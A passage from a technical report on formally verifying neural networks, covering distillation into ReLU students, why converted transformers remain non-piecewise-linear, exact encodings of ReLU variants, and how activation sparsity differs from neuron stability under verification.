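Reinforcement-learning controllers are good candidates for distillation because many make simple decisions from complicated inputs. In *Bridging Dimensions*, Geng, Baldauf and colleagues (2023) started with convolutional networks that use camera images to control a pendulum, a car on a hill and a cart balancing a pole. They trained small students that receive the physical state instead, such as an angle and a velocity, which reduces thousands of inputs to two or four.

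Training minimised the students' squared error and kept their outputs from changing too quickly with the input, which makes the students easier to verify. The verification tool POLAR then computed outer bounds on the states the system could reach. These bounds are sound but not exact, so a safe system can fail the check. With four students for the pendulum and the cart and ten for the car, each covering part of the starting region, the method confirmed between 72% and 79% of the truly safe starting cells. With a single student for the pendulum, it confirmed only 47%. Each task took about six hours.

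*Cocktail* (2021) similarly distils several expert controllers into one student and verifies it by enclosing it in polynomials. Slowly changing outputs also help here because the polynomials need fewer subdivisions. But such tools can often handle smooth activations directly, so verifying a student with them doesn't show that it had to use ReLU.

One method does require ReLU, so a smooth controller must be converted before the method can be applied. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) turns a ReLU controller with discrete actions into a decision tree that chooses the same action for every input. Verifying the tree was 21 times faster than verifying the network on the car-on-a-hill task and twice as fast on the cart-and-pole task. Because the two are equivalent, a proof about the tree also holds for the network, which can stay in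 use.

None of these studies distils a network with smooth hidden layers into a ReLU student and reports an exact verifier's results for both networks. The claim that such distillation makes smooth networks easier to verify is therefore an inference from work on ReLU teachers, tables and incomplete verifiers.

### Disagreement between samples

Distillation measures the gap between student and teacher only at sampled inputs. The average gap can also be small even when the student makes large errors on some of those inputs. For example, the mean squared error can be 0.003 when the student's steering angle is off by 31 degrees on 1% of images and matches the teacher's exactly on the rest.

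Away from the samples, the gap can grow. If the outputs differ by at most e at every sample, and every input lies within distance r of some sample, then they differ by at most

e + (L_s + L_t)·r

everywhere, where L_s and L_t limit how fast the student's and the teacher's outputs can change per unit of distance. With five inputs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, a grid with 20 values per input needs 3.2 million samples and gives r = 0.025. DAVE-2 has 30,000 inputs, and even two values for each would require 2³⁰⁰⁰⁰ samples.

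Lamb, Brunel and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Knowledge Distillation*, measured how quickly student and teacher stop agreeing as inputs move away from test images. They distilled image classifiers into students roughly 40–50% smaller, then used an attack to search around each image for an input that the two networks classified differently. They also trained students with a modified loss that compares the networks at the nearby point where their outputs differ most. The table gives the share of test images on which student and teacher agreed and the attack found no disagreement nearby.

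| Dataset | Largest change per pixel | Standard distillation | Modified loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 0.025 | 96.3% | 97.3% |
| MNIST | 0.2 | 68.7% | 91.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 4/255 | 86.8% | 93.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 20/255 | 43.6% | 78.8% |
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 4/255 | 60.0% | 80.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 20/255 | 13.0% | 43.0% |

These percentages are optimistic, because an attack can miss a disagreement that exists. On 40% of CIFAR-10 images, the standard student and its teacher either disagreed from the start or were made to disagree by a barely visible change of 4/255 per pixel. The teachers were trained to resist such attacks, so the student's answer was probably the one that changed in most cases. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) reports that teachers trained this way can also improve the robustness that verifiers can prove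 for ReLU students.

Lamb and colleagues also computed guaranteed limits on the gap. For the standard CIFAR-10 student, the largest difference in class probability that the attack found averaged 0.28 at an input change of 4/255, while the provable limit averaged 0.67. At 8/255 the limit was 0.98, which is almost uninformative because the difference can't exceed 1. The modified loss lowered it only to 0.86. All these networks used ReLU, so a change of activation did not cause the disagreement.

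### Carrying a proof back to the teacher

As with in-place conversion, the simplest way to rely on a proof is to deploy the network it covers. Here that network is the student, and Shriver and colleagues intend it to be deployed. The student then has to be good enough for the job, and its accuracy on the task matters more than its resemblance to the teacher.

Using the student to prove a property of the teacher requires a bound on the difference between their outputs over the whole input region. If the outputs never differ by more than δ, then proving that the student's output stays above c + δ is enough to show that the teacher's stays above c. For a classifier, the student's top score must lead every other score by more than 2δ, because the top score can be δ too high and another score δ too low. But proving the bound δ means analyzing the teacher, with its size and smooth activations,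 which distillation was supposed to avoid.

Certifying a student's error against its teacher can be feasible for moderate networks. *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics* (2025) trained a ReLU teacher with five layers of 1,024 neurons to predict a chaotic system, distilled it into a student with five layers of 128, and certified the student's error relative to the teacher. The verification procedure encloses the teacher between linear bounds and doesn't need to solve it exactly.

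Geng and colleagues used statistics instead. In each small region of starting states, they ran teacher and student from 60 random states and recorded the largest distance between each pair of trajectories. They took the 58th smallest of these distances as the bound and widened the student's reachable states by that amount. A new random start stays within the bound with probability at least 95%. The bound may not hold for every starting state, and for the car on a hill about 2% of the cells that the method declared safe were unsafe in simulation. *Distillation Based Robustness Verification with PAC Guarantees* (Indri et al., 2024) derives how many training samples are enough for a student's proved robustness to carry over to its teacher with high probability.

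Other methods shrink the network without sampling. In *Simplifying Neural Networks using Formal Verification*, Gokulanathan, Feldsher and colleagues (2019) looked for neurons in the 45 collision-avoidance networks that are zero for every input and can therefore be removed without changing the function. They could remove only 4% of neurons on average and about 10% in the best network. Nearly half of their queries timed out, so the true share may be higher, but simulations had already ruled out about 93% of neurons as candidates.

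In *Fully Automatic Neural Network Reduction for Formal Verification*, Ladner and Althoff (2023) find neurons whose outputs barely vary over the input region being checked, replace them with constants, and add the possible error to the next layer as an interval. Any property proved for the reduced network then also holds for the original over that region. The method works for ReLU, sigmoid and tanh, but the reduction generally has to be repeated for each new region. The remaining neurons also keep their activation, so a reduced smooth network is still smooth and a ReLU-only verifier still can't handle it.

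## Which converted networks are actually piecewise linear

An exact ReLU verifier works only if the whole network is piecewise linear. Replacing every GELU or SiLU with ReLU achieves that only if all the other operations are already piecewise linear. This is true of most fully connected and convolutional networks, but not of transformers. In current language models, even the feed-forward layers aren't piecewise linear after the replacement, because they are gated.

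### Fully connected and convolutional networks

A network is piecewise linear if each of its operations is, because feeding one piecewise-linear function into another gives a piecewise-linear function. Fully connected layers, convolutions, average pooling and skip connections are all affine. Batch normalisation subtracts a mean and divides by a standard deviation. During training these come from the current batch, but at inference they are stored constants, so the operation is affine and can be merged into a neighbouring layer. Max-pooling outputs the largest of a few numbers, which gives the verifier one linear case per number. It can also be written with ReLU, since max(a, b) = b + max(0, a − b).

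The verifier can ignore a final softmax when checking a property about the predicted class. Softmax preserves the order of the scores, so the verifier can work with the scores directly.

The fully connected network and the ResNet-18 that Shvetsov and colleagues converted are therefore piecewise linear. Some convolutional networks, such as EfficientNet, are not piecewise linear even after conversion. EfficientNet multiplies its channels by factors that come from a sigmoid, and replacing its SiLU activations with ReLU leaves those multiplications in place.

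### What remains in a transformer

An attention head computes a query, a key and a value from each token's vector with linear maps. A token's scores s₁, …, sₙ are the dot products of its query with each key, divided by a constant. Softmax turns these scores into positive weights that sum to 1, aⱼ = exp(sⱼ)/Σₗ exp(sₗ), and the head outputs the weighted sum of the values, Σⱼ aⱼvⱼ. Layer normalisation divides a vector by its own standard deviation, which changes with the input even at inference.

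| Part of the transformer | Nonlinear operations after the swap |
|---|---|
| Attention scores | products of query and key entries |
| Softmax | exponentials, division |
| Weighted sum of values | products of weights and value entries |
| Layer normalisation | squares, square root, division |
| Plain feed-forward layer | ReLU only |
| Gated feed-forward layer | ReLU, products of gate and up entries |

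The converted Falcon and BERT-Large have piecewise-linear feed-forward layers, but neither network as a whole is piecewise linear. In the converted Llama, even the feed-forward layers are not piecewise linear. The second stage of the recipe by Mirzadeh and colleagues adds ReLUs after the normalisation layers but leaves the normalisation in place.

These operations are a practical obstacle for exact tools. The successor to Reluplex, described in *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024), has an exact search that handles ReLU, maximum, absolute value, sign, rounding and clipping, but not sigmoid, tanh, softmax or products of two variables. A separate mode refines the approximation of sigmoid and tanh step by step. The tool uses only fixed relaxations for softmax and products, even when it passes the problem to a MILP solver.

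Researchers disagree about which part of attention makes it hard to verify. *Vertex-Softmax* (2026) attributes the difficulty to softmax, while Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, attribute it to the dot products. Proofs by Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, support the second view. If each score has a known interval and the values are fixed, finding the worst case takes little more than sorting the values. *Vertex-Softmax* solves this problem exactly. But if the tokens vary within boxes, finding the worst case for one head is NP-hard even with only two tokens. Fixing the token that supplies the query makes the problem solvable in polynomial time again.

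NP-hardness alone doesn't set attention apart, because verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. What attention lacks is a finite list of linear cases.

Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Are Transformers More Robust?*, removed as many of the operations that aren't piecewise linear as they could. They used ReLU in the feed-forward layers, replaced softmax with sparsemax, a piecewise-linear function whose outputs also sum to 1, and dropped the division from layer normalisation. The products in attention remained, so the verification problem still needed quadratic constraints, whereas a similar-sized network without attention needed only mixed-integer linear programming (MILP).

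Their one-layer transformer gave lane-departure warnings based on ten time steps of 14 measurements. Even with changes allowed only to the last time step, the encoding had about 700 quadratic constraints, 4,000 linear ones and 2,500 binary variables. The solver averaged 39 minutes on five test inputs, including runs that reached the limit of about an hour. Tighter bounds and a search that started close to the original input cut the average to under four minutes.

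The replacements did not reduce accuracy on this task. The simplified transformer scored 98.3%, against 98.0% with softmax and full layer normalisation. But Liao and colleagues trained both models from scratch, so it is unknown whether a large pretrained transformer would recover from the same changes.

### Why a ReLU gate is not enough

In a gated layer with ReLU, each entry of the hidden vector is max(0, g)·u, where g and u are both linear in the layer's input. The entry is zero when g is negative and quadratic in the input when g is positive.

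Consider a single input x between −1 and 1, with g = x and u = 1 − x. The output y is 0 for x ≤ 0 and x − x² for x > 0. If we want to prove that y < 0.28, the property holds because the largest output is 0.25, at x = 0.5. In a plain ReLU layer, fixing the neuron as on would leave a linear program, which always has an optimum at a corner of the allowed region. Here the on case runs from x = 0 to x = 1, and y is 0 at both ends, so checking the corners misses the maximum between them.

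A verifier can instead enclose the product between planes. If g lies between g₋ and g₊, and u between u₋ and u₊, then two upper bounds on g·u are

u₊g + g₋u − g₋u₊ and u₋g + g₊u − g₊u₋

In the open case, both g and u lie between 0 and 1, so the bounds reduce to y ≤ x and y ≤ 1 − x. Together they allow y = 0.5, twice the true maximum of 0.25. Splitting at x = 0.4 lowers the bound to 0.30, and another split at 0.7 lowers it to 0.27, which proves the property. But the bound reaches 0.25 only if a split falls exactly at x = 0.5. With a ReLU gate, as with a smooth activation, splitting therefore shrinks the error but isn't guaranteed to remove it.

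Verifiers differ in how they use the two planes. Shi and colleagues blend them into one plane and tune the blend to tighten the final bound. Liu and colleagues start from the lower of the two at each point, which is tighter but no longer linear. They write this minimum with ReLU, as min(A, B) = A − max(0, A − B), and then apply existing relaxations for ReLU networks. This made verification more precise on most of their tasks, but it still only bounds the product.

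With several inputs, g·u usually curves upwards in some directions and downwards in others, so solvers for convex problems can't handle it exactly either.

One benefit of the ReLU gate is that if it is closed for every input in the region, the neuron contributes exactly zero and the product drops out of the problem. This almost never happens with a SiLU gate.

### Classifying the ReLU variants

The variants that developers use to increase sparsity or speed differ in what they require from an exact encoding.

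| Variant | Formula | Type | Exact encoding for one neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | max(0, x) | piecewise linear | one binary variable |
| Shifted ReLU | max(0, x − b) | piecewise linear | one binary variable |
| Thresholded ReLU | x if x ≥ t, otherwise 0 | piecewise linear with a jump | one binary variable and a convention at t |
| Squared ReLU | max(0, x)² | piecewise quadratic | one binary variable and a square |
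| ReLU gate | max(0, g)·u | piecewise quadratic | one binary variable and a product |
| dReLU | max(0, g)·max(0, u) | piecewise quadratic | two binary variables and a product |

Subtracting the shift b from the bias of the preceding linear map turns **shifted ReLU** into an ordinary ReLU, so any ReLU verifier can handle it without a new encoding.

**Thresholded ReLU**, which Song and colleagues apply as the last step of ProSparse, jumps from 0 to t when the pre-activation reaches t. (*Towards the Connection between Activation Sparsity and Flat Minima* (2026) notes that the jump hinders training from scratch.) For a pre-activation p between l and h, with t between them, a MILP encoding of the output a is

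tδ ≤ a ≤ hδ and p − t(1 − δ) ≤ a ≤ p − l(1 − δ)

where δ is 0 or 1. Setting δ = 0 gives a = 0 and p ≤ t, and setting δ = 1 gives a = p and p ≥ t. At p = t the constraints allow both outputs, because MILP solvers can't express a strict inequality. Proofs remain valid, but a counterexample with p exactly at t may be false, so the verifier should run the network on it to check.

The alternative is to require p ≤ t − η when δ = 0, for a tiny η. Liao and colleagues handle a jump inside sparsemax similarly, with η = 10⁻⁶. The margin removes the ambiguity but also excludes a thin band of pre-activations that could contain a real counterexample.

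Methods that split the input set can handle jumps directly. *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation Functions* (Antal, Masara and Ábrahám, 2023) treats the unit step exactly by dividing the set of reachable values at the threshold and applying a different linear map to each part. Thresholded ReLU would need the same division, with the upper part left unchanged. An SMT tool can encode this function as a choice between two sets of linear constraints, which Marabou's exact search accepts.

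**Squared ReLU** is harder to encode, although *ReLU² Wins* rates it the best of four activations for fast language models. It needs the constraint a = r² with r = max(0, p), which neither MILP nor SMT over linear arithmetic can express. With every neuron's state fixed, the network is a polynomial whose degree can double with each layer, reaching 1,024 after ten layers. The boundaries between different combinations of neuron states become curved from the second layer on. *Q-Sparse* (2024) applies squared ReLU to the gate of a gated layer, which makes each entry cubic where the gate is open.

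**dReLU** outputs exactly zero for three of the four sign combinations of its two factors. In the example above, extending the input range to x = 2 would let the ReLU-gated output fall to −2, while dReLU would output zero for every x above 1. Song and colleagues chose dReLU to produce more zeros, but it also limits the quadratic product a verifier must handle to inputs where both factors are positive.

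Shifted and thresholded ReLU make a feed-forward layer piecewise linear only if the layer has no gate. The ProSparse version of Llama 2 applies its thresholded ReLU to the gate, but the layer still multiplies the gate's output by a second linear projection of the input, so it is not piecewise linear.

### Branching on ReLUs in vision transformers

A transformer with ReLU is not piecewise linear, but its ReLUs can still help a verifier that also handles other nonlinearities. Shi and colleagues tested this with GenBaB, their extension of branch and bound to general nonlinear functions. They trained four small vision transformers with ReLU feed-forward layers on CIFAR-10 images, including images altered to mislead the network.

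Each pixel could change by up to 1/255, and the verifier had 300 seconds to prove that the label stayed the same. The test excluded images that basic bound propagation could already verify and images for which an attack found a counterexample. It kept at most 100 images per model.

| Model | Images | Proved without branching | Branching on ReLUs only | Branching on all nonlinearities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
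| 1 layer, 3 heads | 67 | 1 | 47 | 49 |
| 1 layer, 6 heads | 92 | 3 | 70 | 72 |
| 2 layers, 3 heads | 72 | 11 | 63 | 65 |
| 2 layers, 6 heads | 69 | 7 | 55 | 56 |

Across the four models, the number of proofs rose from 22 without branching to 235 with branching on ReLUs and 242 with branching on everything. Branching on ReLUs alone accounts for 97% of the improvement. Two rules for choosing which ReLU to branch on gave identical counts. The bounds on attention and normalisation still contained errors, but for most images these were too small to prevent a proof.

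A benchmark from electricity-grid planning gave a similar result. It combines a ReLU network with sines, sigmoids, squares and products. Of the 22 instances without a known counterexample, the verifier proved 16 without branching, 18 or 21 by branching only on ReLUs, depending on the branching rule, and all 22 by branching on all the nonlinearities.

The small pixel changes probably favoured ReLU splitting. If a neuron's pre-activation has a range of width w that includes zero, the tightest linear enclosure of the ReLU has a gap of up to w/4. For a product in attention of two numbers with ranges of widths w₁ and w₂, the gap between the true value and the lower of the two planes is up to w₁w₂/4. Halving all the widths therefore halves the ReLU gap but cuts the product gap to a quarter. With larger changes to the image, attention should account for more of the error, and splitting ReLUs alone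 should help less. The experiments don't test this, because they compare the two ways of splitting transformers only for changes of 1/255.

They also don't show that a ReLU transformer is easier to verify than a GELU one, because there was no GELU version for comparison. Much of the verifier's gain from splitting ReLUs came from removing errors caused by ReLU's own kink. Over a range of width 0.5 centred on zero, a linear enclosure of ReLU has a gap of 0.125, while for GELU the gap is at most 0.025. GELU can therefore start with tighter bounds, though splitting can't make it exactly linear. GenBaB can also split GELU neurons, so a fair test would run it on ReLU and GELU versions trained the same way.

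These vision transformers used ReLU from the start, so the experiment didn't involve conversion either. They had at most two layers, yet 58 of the 300 images remained unproved even with splitting on every nonlinearity. Llama 7B has 32 layers, and after conversion its gated feed-forward layers still contain products that the vision transformers don't have.

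## Why neurons that are usually zero can still be undecided for a verifier

A verifier has to branch on a ReLU neuron only if the neuron could be either on or off within the input region. Many neurons in a converted language model may need branching even though most of its activations are zero, because sparsity percentages are measured on single inputs, while a proof has to cover every input in the region.

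### Sparsity and stability

Let p(x) be a neuron's pre-activation on input x. The neuron's sparsity is the probability that p(x) ≤ 0 when x comes from the data. The activation sparsity of a layer or model is the average of this probability over its neurons.

Whether a neuron is stable depends on the input region being verified. Let l and u be the smallest and largest values of its pre-activation p(x) in that region. The neuron is stably off if u ≤ 0, stably on if l ≥ 0, and unstable if l < 0 < u. A verifier can replace a stably off neuron with zero and a stably on neuron with its pre-activation, without a case split, so only unstable neurons keep the ReLU's kink at zero.

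De Bartolomeis, Clarysse and colleagues (2023), in *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations*, average instability over n data points and m neurons:

unstable share = (1/mn) · Σᵢ Σⱼ 1[lⱼ(xᵢ) ≤ 0 ≤ uⱼ(xᵢ)]

Here lⱼ(xᵢ) and uⱼ(xᵢ) bound neuron j over the region around data point xᵢ, and the bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Replacing the condition with pⱼ(xᵢ) ≤ 0 gives the activation sparsity. Sparsity doesn't depend on the region, so it is the same whether the verifier has to cover small or large input changes, while the unstable share can only grow as the region grows.

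### How far from zero is far enough

Suppose the absolute values of a first-layer neuron's weights add up to 10 (‖w‖₁ = 10). Within a box of radius ε = 0.05 around a data point, the neuron's pre-activation can rise or fall by at most 0.05 × 10 = 0.5. It rises the most when each input moves by 0.05 in the direction of its weight's sign, and falls the most when each input moves the opposite way.

| Pre-activation at the data point | Output | Range over the box | Status |
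|---|---|---|---|
| −0.6 | 0 | −1.1 to −0.1 | stably off |
| −0.3 | 0 | −0.8 to 0.2 | unstable |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.2 to 0.8 | unstable |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.1 to 1.1 | stably on |

At −0.6 and at −0.3 the neuron outputs the same zero and counts equally towards sparsity, but only at −0.6 can the verifier ignore it. In general, a first-layer neuron is stable over a box around x₀ exactly when

|p(x₀)| ≥ ε·‖w‖₁

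(If some inputs are already at the end of their allowed range, such as black pixels, the pre-activation can't move quite as far.)

The shape of the input region also matters. In *Adversarial robustness of sparse local Lipschitz predictors*, Muthukumar and Sulam (2022) limit the Euclidean length of the input change instead, and prove that a neuron that is off stays off for any change no longer than |p(x₀)|/‖w‖₂. For a neuron with 100 weights of size 0.1, ‖w‖₁ is 10 and ‖w‖₂ is 1. Input changes within a box of radius 0.05 can therefore move its pre-activation by up to 0.5, while changes within a ball of the same radius can move it by up to 0.05.

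Doubling a neuron's weights and bias doubles both sides of the stability condition, so a more negative pre-activation doesn't necessarily make the neuron more stable. Stability depends on |p|/‖w‖₁, the distance to the kink in units of the input. The published histograms for Falcon and Llama show p without the weight norms, so we can't tell from them which neurons are stable.

The table below applies the margin condition to four first-layer neurons with a reach of 0.5, assuming their pre-activations are normally distributed over the data.

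| Mean | Standard deviation | Zero outputs | Data points where the neuron is unstable |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1 | 97.7% | 6% |
| −0.2 | 0.1 | 97.7% | 99.9% |
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 38% |
| 2 | 1 | 2.3% | 6% |

The top two neurons are zero equally often, but the first is nearly always stable and the second almost never is. The bottom neuron is hardly ever zero, yet it is as stable as the first.

### Two opposite layers

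The neurons in a layer can almost always output zero and still all be unstable. Suppose the data are images with 2,000 pixels, each between 0 and 1, and nearly all the images are plain grey. Pair up the pixels and give each pair (a, b) a neuron with pre-activation 5a − 5b − 0.3. On a plain image a = b, so all 1,000 pre-activations are −0.3 and the neurons output zero. But ‖w‖₁ is 10, so within a box of radius 0.05 around the image, each pre-activation can reach 0.2. No two neurons share a pixel, so all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations of on and off occur inside the box.

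Changing the −0.3 to +6 puts every pre-activation between 1 and 11 for every possible image, so the layer never outputs a zero and every neuron is stably on. The verifier can therefore treat the layer as a linear map. But the layer is useless for fast inference because it has no zeros to skip, whereas the mostly-zero layer would be ideal.

A verifier does not need to split stably on or stably off neurons, but stably off neurons also stop changes in the input from passing through them to later layers. Sparsity therefore helps a verifier when the pre-activations of the zero neurons are far enough below zero to stay negative for every input being verified. It helps only after conversion to ReLU, because a GELU neuron whose pre-activation ranges from −1.1 to −0.1 is still curved over that range, even though the sign is certain.

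### Deeper layers and loose bounds

Beyond the first layer, the exact l and u are hard to compute because doing so is itself a verification problem. Verifiers instead use bounds that are guaranteed to contain the true range but may be wider, so some neurons look unstable when they aren't.

*Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with one input x between 0 and 1 and two neurons, x + 2 and 2 − x. Both neurons are always on, and their sum is always 4. Interval arithmetic bounds the first between 2 and 3 and the second between 1 and 2, so it bounds their sum between 3 and 5. If a neuron in the next layer subtracts 4.5 from the sum, its true pre-activation is always −0.5, but the computed range is −1.5 to 0.5, so the verifier treats the neuron as unstable.

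Xiao and colleagues also measured how often this happens in a small convolutional network for recognising handwritten digits, with ε = 0.1. The table gives the average number of neurons per image that each method left undecided.

| Bounds | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact verifier's own | 61 | 185 | 32 |
| Improved interval arithmetic | 61 | 186 | 43 |
| Plain interval arithmetic | 61 | 188 | 70 |

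In the first layer the methods agree, as they should, because interval arithmetic is exact there. The third layer has 100 neurons, and plain interval arithmetic leaves 70 of them undecided when at most 32 really are. ("At most" because the exact verifier computed its bounds with linear programs, which relax the earlier ReLUs, so even its count may include some stable neurons.)

More computation can remove this false instability. *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (Duong, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which linear programming narrows a neuron's initial range from [−0.16, 0.9] to [0, 0.9], which settles the neuron as on. Another neuron's range narrows from [−0.42, 0.16] to [−0.3, 0.09], but that neuron stays undecided.

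A neuron can also become stable partway through the search. In the two-neuron example from the start of this report, p and q are opposites, so assuming that one neuron is on forces the other off. Duong and colleagues' verifier looks for such neurons after every split. Together with parallel search and restarts, this check let it solve 12 times as many problems as its predecessor.

True instability can also grow with depth, since earlier layers may amplify a change before it reaches the neuron. Muthukumar and Sulam divide a neuron's margin by the largest factor by which the earlier layers can stretch distances. Suppose a neuron in the fourth layer stays off for any change of up to 0.4 in its own input, and each of the three earlier layers can double a distance. The neuron is then guaranteed to stay off only for changes of up to 0.4/8 = 0.05 in the network's input.

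Their stretch factor leaves out neurons that are certain to stay off, since these pass nothing on. In typical settings, this made it two to three times smaller than the usual global factor, a measured benefit of having neurons that are zero with a margin. In their digit classifier, at most half of each layer's neurons were active on any test image, but more neurons changed state as the changes to the image grew.

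### Different tokens, different neurons

A language model's sparsity can stay steady while the set of active neurons keeps changing, because different tokens activate different neurons, as *BitSparse* points out.

Mirzadeh and colleagues measured how quickly the set of used neurons grows. They define aggregated sparsity as the share of neurons that have not been active for any of the first t tokens. In OPT 6.7B, which used ReLU from the start, 97% of activations were zero on a single token, but after 150 tokens of Wikipedia text only about half the neurons were still unused.

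This is far more reuse than chance would produce. If each neuron were on for a random 3% of tokens, the unused share after 150 tokens would be 0.97¹⁵⁰, or about 1%. Mirzadeh and colleagues generated batches of 16 tokens using only the weights already loaded for earlier tokens, and alternated these with normal batches. This raised perplexity only slightly, while using a random set of neurons raised it much more.

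The half of the neurons that did activate matters more for verification. A neuron that is on for one token and off for another is unstable over any region that contains both inputs. Since only 3% of neurons are on at a time, few can be on for all 150 tokens, so a region containing all 150 inputs would leave nearly half of the neurons unstable. The small rise in perplexity doesn't make verification easier, because a proof can't omit a neuron just because it usually contributes little.

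Sparsity aggregated over many tokens doesn't show how many neurons would switch within a small region around one token's internal vector, because two tokens in a text can have very different vectors. Attacks on image classifiers provide better evidence about how many neurons switch under small changes.

### Attacks that switch neurons on

Some hardware saves time and energy by skipping zeros, so an attacker can slow it down with inputs that activate more neurons. Krithivasan, Sen and Raghunathan (2020), in *Sparsity Turns Adversarial*, built such inputs for four image classifiers. They approximated the number of active neurons with a smooth function, then changed each image step by step to increase that function's value. A second loss term kept the predicted class the same.

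One version of the attack kept the total change to the image below a Euclidean length of 0.8 or 0.9. In the small colour images of CIFAR-10, a change of length 0.9 spread evenly over all the values alters each by about 4/255, which is barely visible. With this limit, sparsity fell by a factor of 1.16 to 1.52, averaging 1.25. Without it, sparsity fell by a factor of 1.55 to 1.82.

These figures imply a minimum number of unstable neurons. If 60% of outputs are initially zero, dividing by 1.25 leaves 48%, so at least 12% of the neurons switched from off to on within the allowed region. According to the paper, the factor could be at most 2 to 3, which fits a rise in active neurons better than a fall in zeros. If 1.25 is the rise in active neurons, the minimum is 10%. The networks were ordinary ReLU classifiers, with between 48% and 74% zeros on normal images.

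The true number of unstable neurons is probably much higher. A neuron is unstable if any image in the region can switch it, and that image can differ from neuron to neuron, whereas the attack has to activate many neurons with a single image. Neurons that switch off during the attack also cancel out some of those that switch on. The attack may also miss the image that activates the most neurons. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, note that most attacks of this kind search for inputs that require heavy computation and don't establish a true maximum.

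Krithivasan and colleagues plotted the pre-activations in the first layer of one network and found that the attack shifted negative values to the right but kept them small, as one would expect if many neurons sit just below zero. They also tried to restore the lost zeros by setting small activations to zero. Thresholds low enough to preserve accuracy made almost no difference, and even thresholds that lowered accuracy by 5% reduced the attack's effect by only 6–8%. They tested this defence only against the version of the attack that doesn't limit the change to the input.

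Müller and Quiring (2024), in *The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and Energy-Latency Attacks*, explain why nearly plain images activate the most neurons. A convolution responds to patterns, so on an image without any, its outputs fall in a narrow band around zero. Batch normalisation then shifts the band, more often upwards than downwards, and a small upward shift is enough to make the whole band positive. On ResNet-18, the share of active outputs was 59% for ordinary photographs, 71% for nearly plain images and 49.5% for random noise.

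These figures don't apply to small boxes around a photograph, because a plain image is usually far from any given photograph. For a property that covers all possible images, though, at least 21% of ResNet-18's neurons would be unstable, which is the difference between the figures for plain images and noise. Because the figures differ this much, a sparsity percentage holds only for the kind of data it was measured on.

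Attackers can also raise the share of active neurons during training. *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning* (2022) reports an increase from 50% to 90% in ResNet-18's first ReLU layer. This attack changes the weights rather than the input, so it is not evidence about stability.

### Counts of unstable neurons

No published work appears to count the unstable neurons in a network converted from GELU or SiLU. Mirzadeh and colleagues report only sparsity, as does the later work on faster inference. The available counts come from small image classifiers that used ReLU from the start.

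Among these, a pruning experiment by Xiao and colleagues comes closest to linking sparsity with stability. Their digit classifier has roughly 4,800 ReLUs, judging by the layer sizes, and on average 503 of them were unstable at ε = 0.1. They then fixed at zero the ReLUs that were active on fewer than 10% of training images, and replaced those that were inactive on fewer than 10% with the identity. The number of unstable ReLUs fell to 278 and average solving time fell from 11.7 to 6.4 seconds, while accuracy dropped only from 98.99% to 98.94%.

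So up to 225 of the 503 unstable neurons, or 45%, were neurons that almost always did the same thing on real images. The verifier still had to consider both of their states, because a small change to the image could switch them. (The number may be somewhat smaller, since fixing a neuron can also stabilise others further on.)

The same trick probably wouldn't work on a large language model. In the converted Falcon, the average neuron is on for 6% of tokens, so at least 40% of neurons are on for less than 10%. Fixing all of these at zero would remove a large part of the network. Aggregated sparsity suggests that many of them are needed for some text, even if they are off for most of it.

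De Bartolomeis and colleagues tracked the number of unstable neurons during training, on CIFAR-10 and on artificial data of two concentric spheres. The number grew when they allowed larger changes to the input and when they moved the two spheres closer together. They suggest that a harder boundary between classes needs more linear pieces, which puts more kinks near the data. If so, two converted models with the same sparsity could differ in stability because one learned a harder task.

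### Which sparsity methods should add margin

Some methods for increasing sparsity move pre-activations away from the kink, while others only produce more zeros. Every row of the table except the last is inferred from how the method works, because nobody has measured those methods' effect on stability.

| Method | What it changes | Expected effect on stability |
|---|---|---|
| Plain ReLU swap | the activation function | pre-activations barely move, so margins stay about the same |
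| Squared ReLU | the size of positive outputs | none, since the kink stays at zero |
| Shifted ReLU | the position of the kink | depends on how many pre-activations lie near the new position |
| Raised threshold in ProSparse | the point where outputs start | small, since the threshold is small |
| ReLU after normalisation | adds kinks near the centre of the data | many more unstable neurons |
| Second ReLU in dReLU | adds a kink to each up value | more certain zeros, but up to two kinks in the other entries |
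| L1 penalty on activations | lowers positive pre-activations | uncertain |
| L1 penalty on weights | lowers ‖w‖₁ | fewer unstable neurons |

Shifted ReLU shows that sparsity can be a poor guide to stability. In the converted Llama, roughly 30% of pre-activations lie between 0 and 1, so moving the kink from 0 to 1 raises the share of zeros from 62% to about 95%. Suppose that input changes within the region being verified can move every pre-activation by up to 1 in either direction. Neurons with pre-activations between −1 and 1 are then unstable if the kink is at 0, and those between 0 and 2 are unstable if it is at 1. Both ranges include the 30% between 0 and 1. The shift therefore improves stability to the extent that more pre-activations lie between −1 and 0 than between 1 and 2. That is likely, since only about 5% lie above 1, but the gain in stability could be much smaller than the gain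 in zeros.

ProSparse's raised threshold works similarly on a smaller scale. The neuron at −0.3 with a reach of 0.5 can rise to 0.2, so a threshold of 0.1 leaves it unstable. A threshold also brings some positive neurons closer to the switching point. Consistent with this, Krithivasan and colleagues found that thresholding did little to restore zeros under attack, although their attack allowed much larger changes.

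The effect of the L1 penalty on activations is harder to predict. The penalty is zero on any input where the neuron is off, whether the pre-activation is −0.6 or −0.01, so it could leave many neurons just below the kink. But a neuron uses the same weights for all inputs, so lowering its pre-activation on the few inputs that activate it may also lower it on the others and widen the margin.

An L1 penalty on the weights, by contrast, directly reduces how far an input change can move a pre-activation. It makes the weights sparse but doesn't penalize nonzero activations. When Xiao and colleagues added this penalty to their digit classifier's training, the average number of unstable ReLUs fell from 1,518 to 505.

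## How hard ReLU and smooth networks are for verifiers

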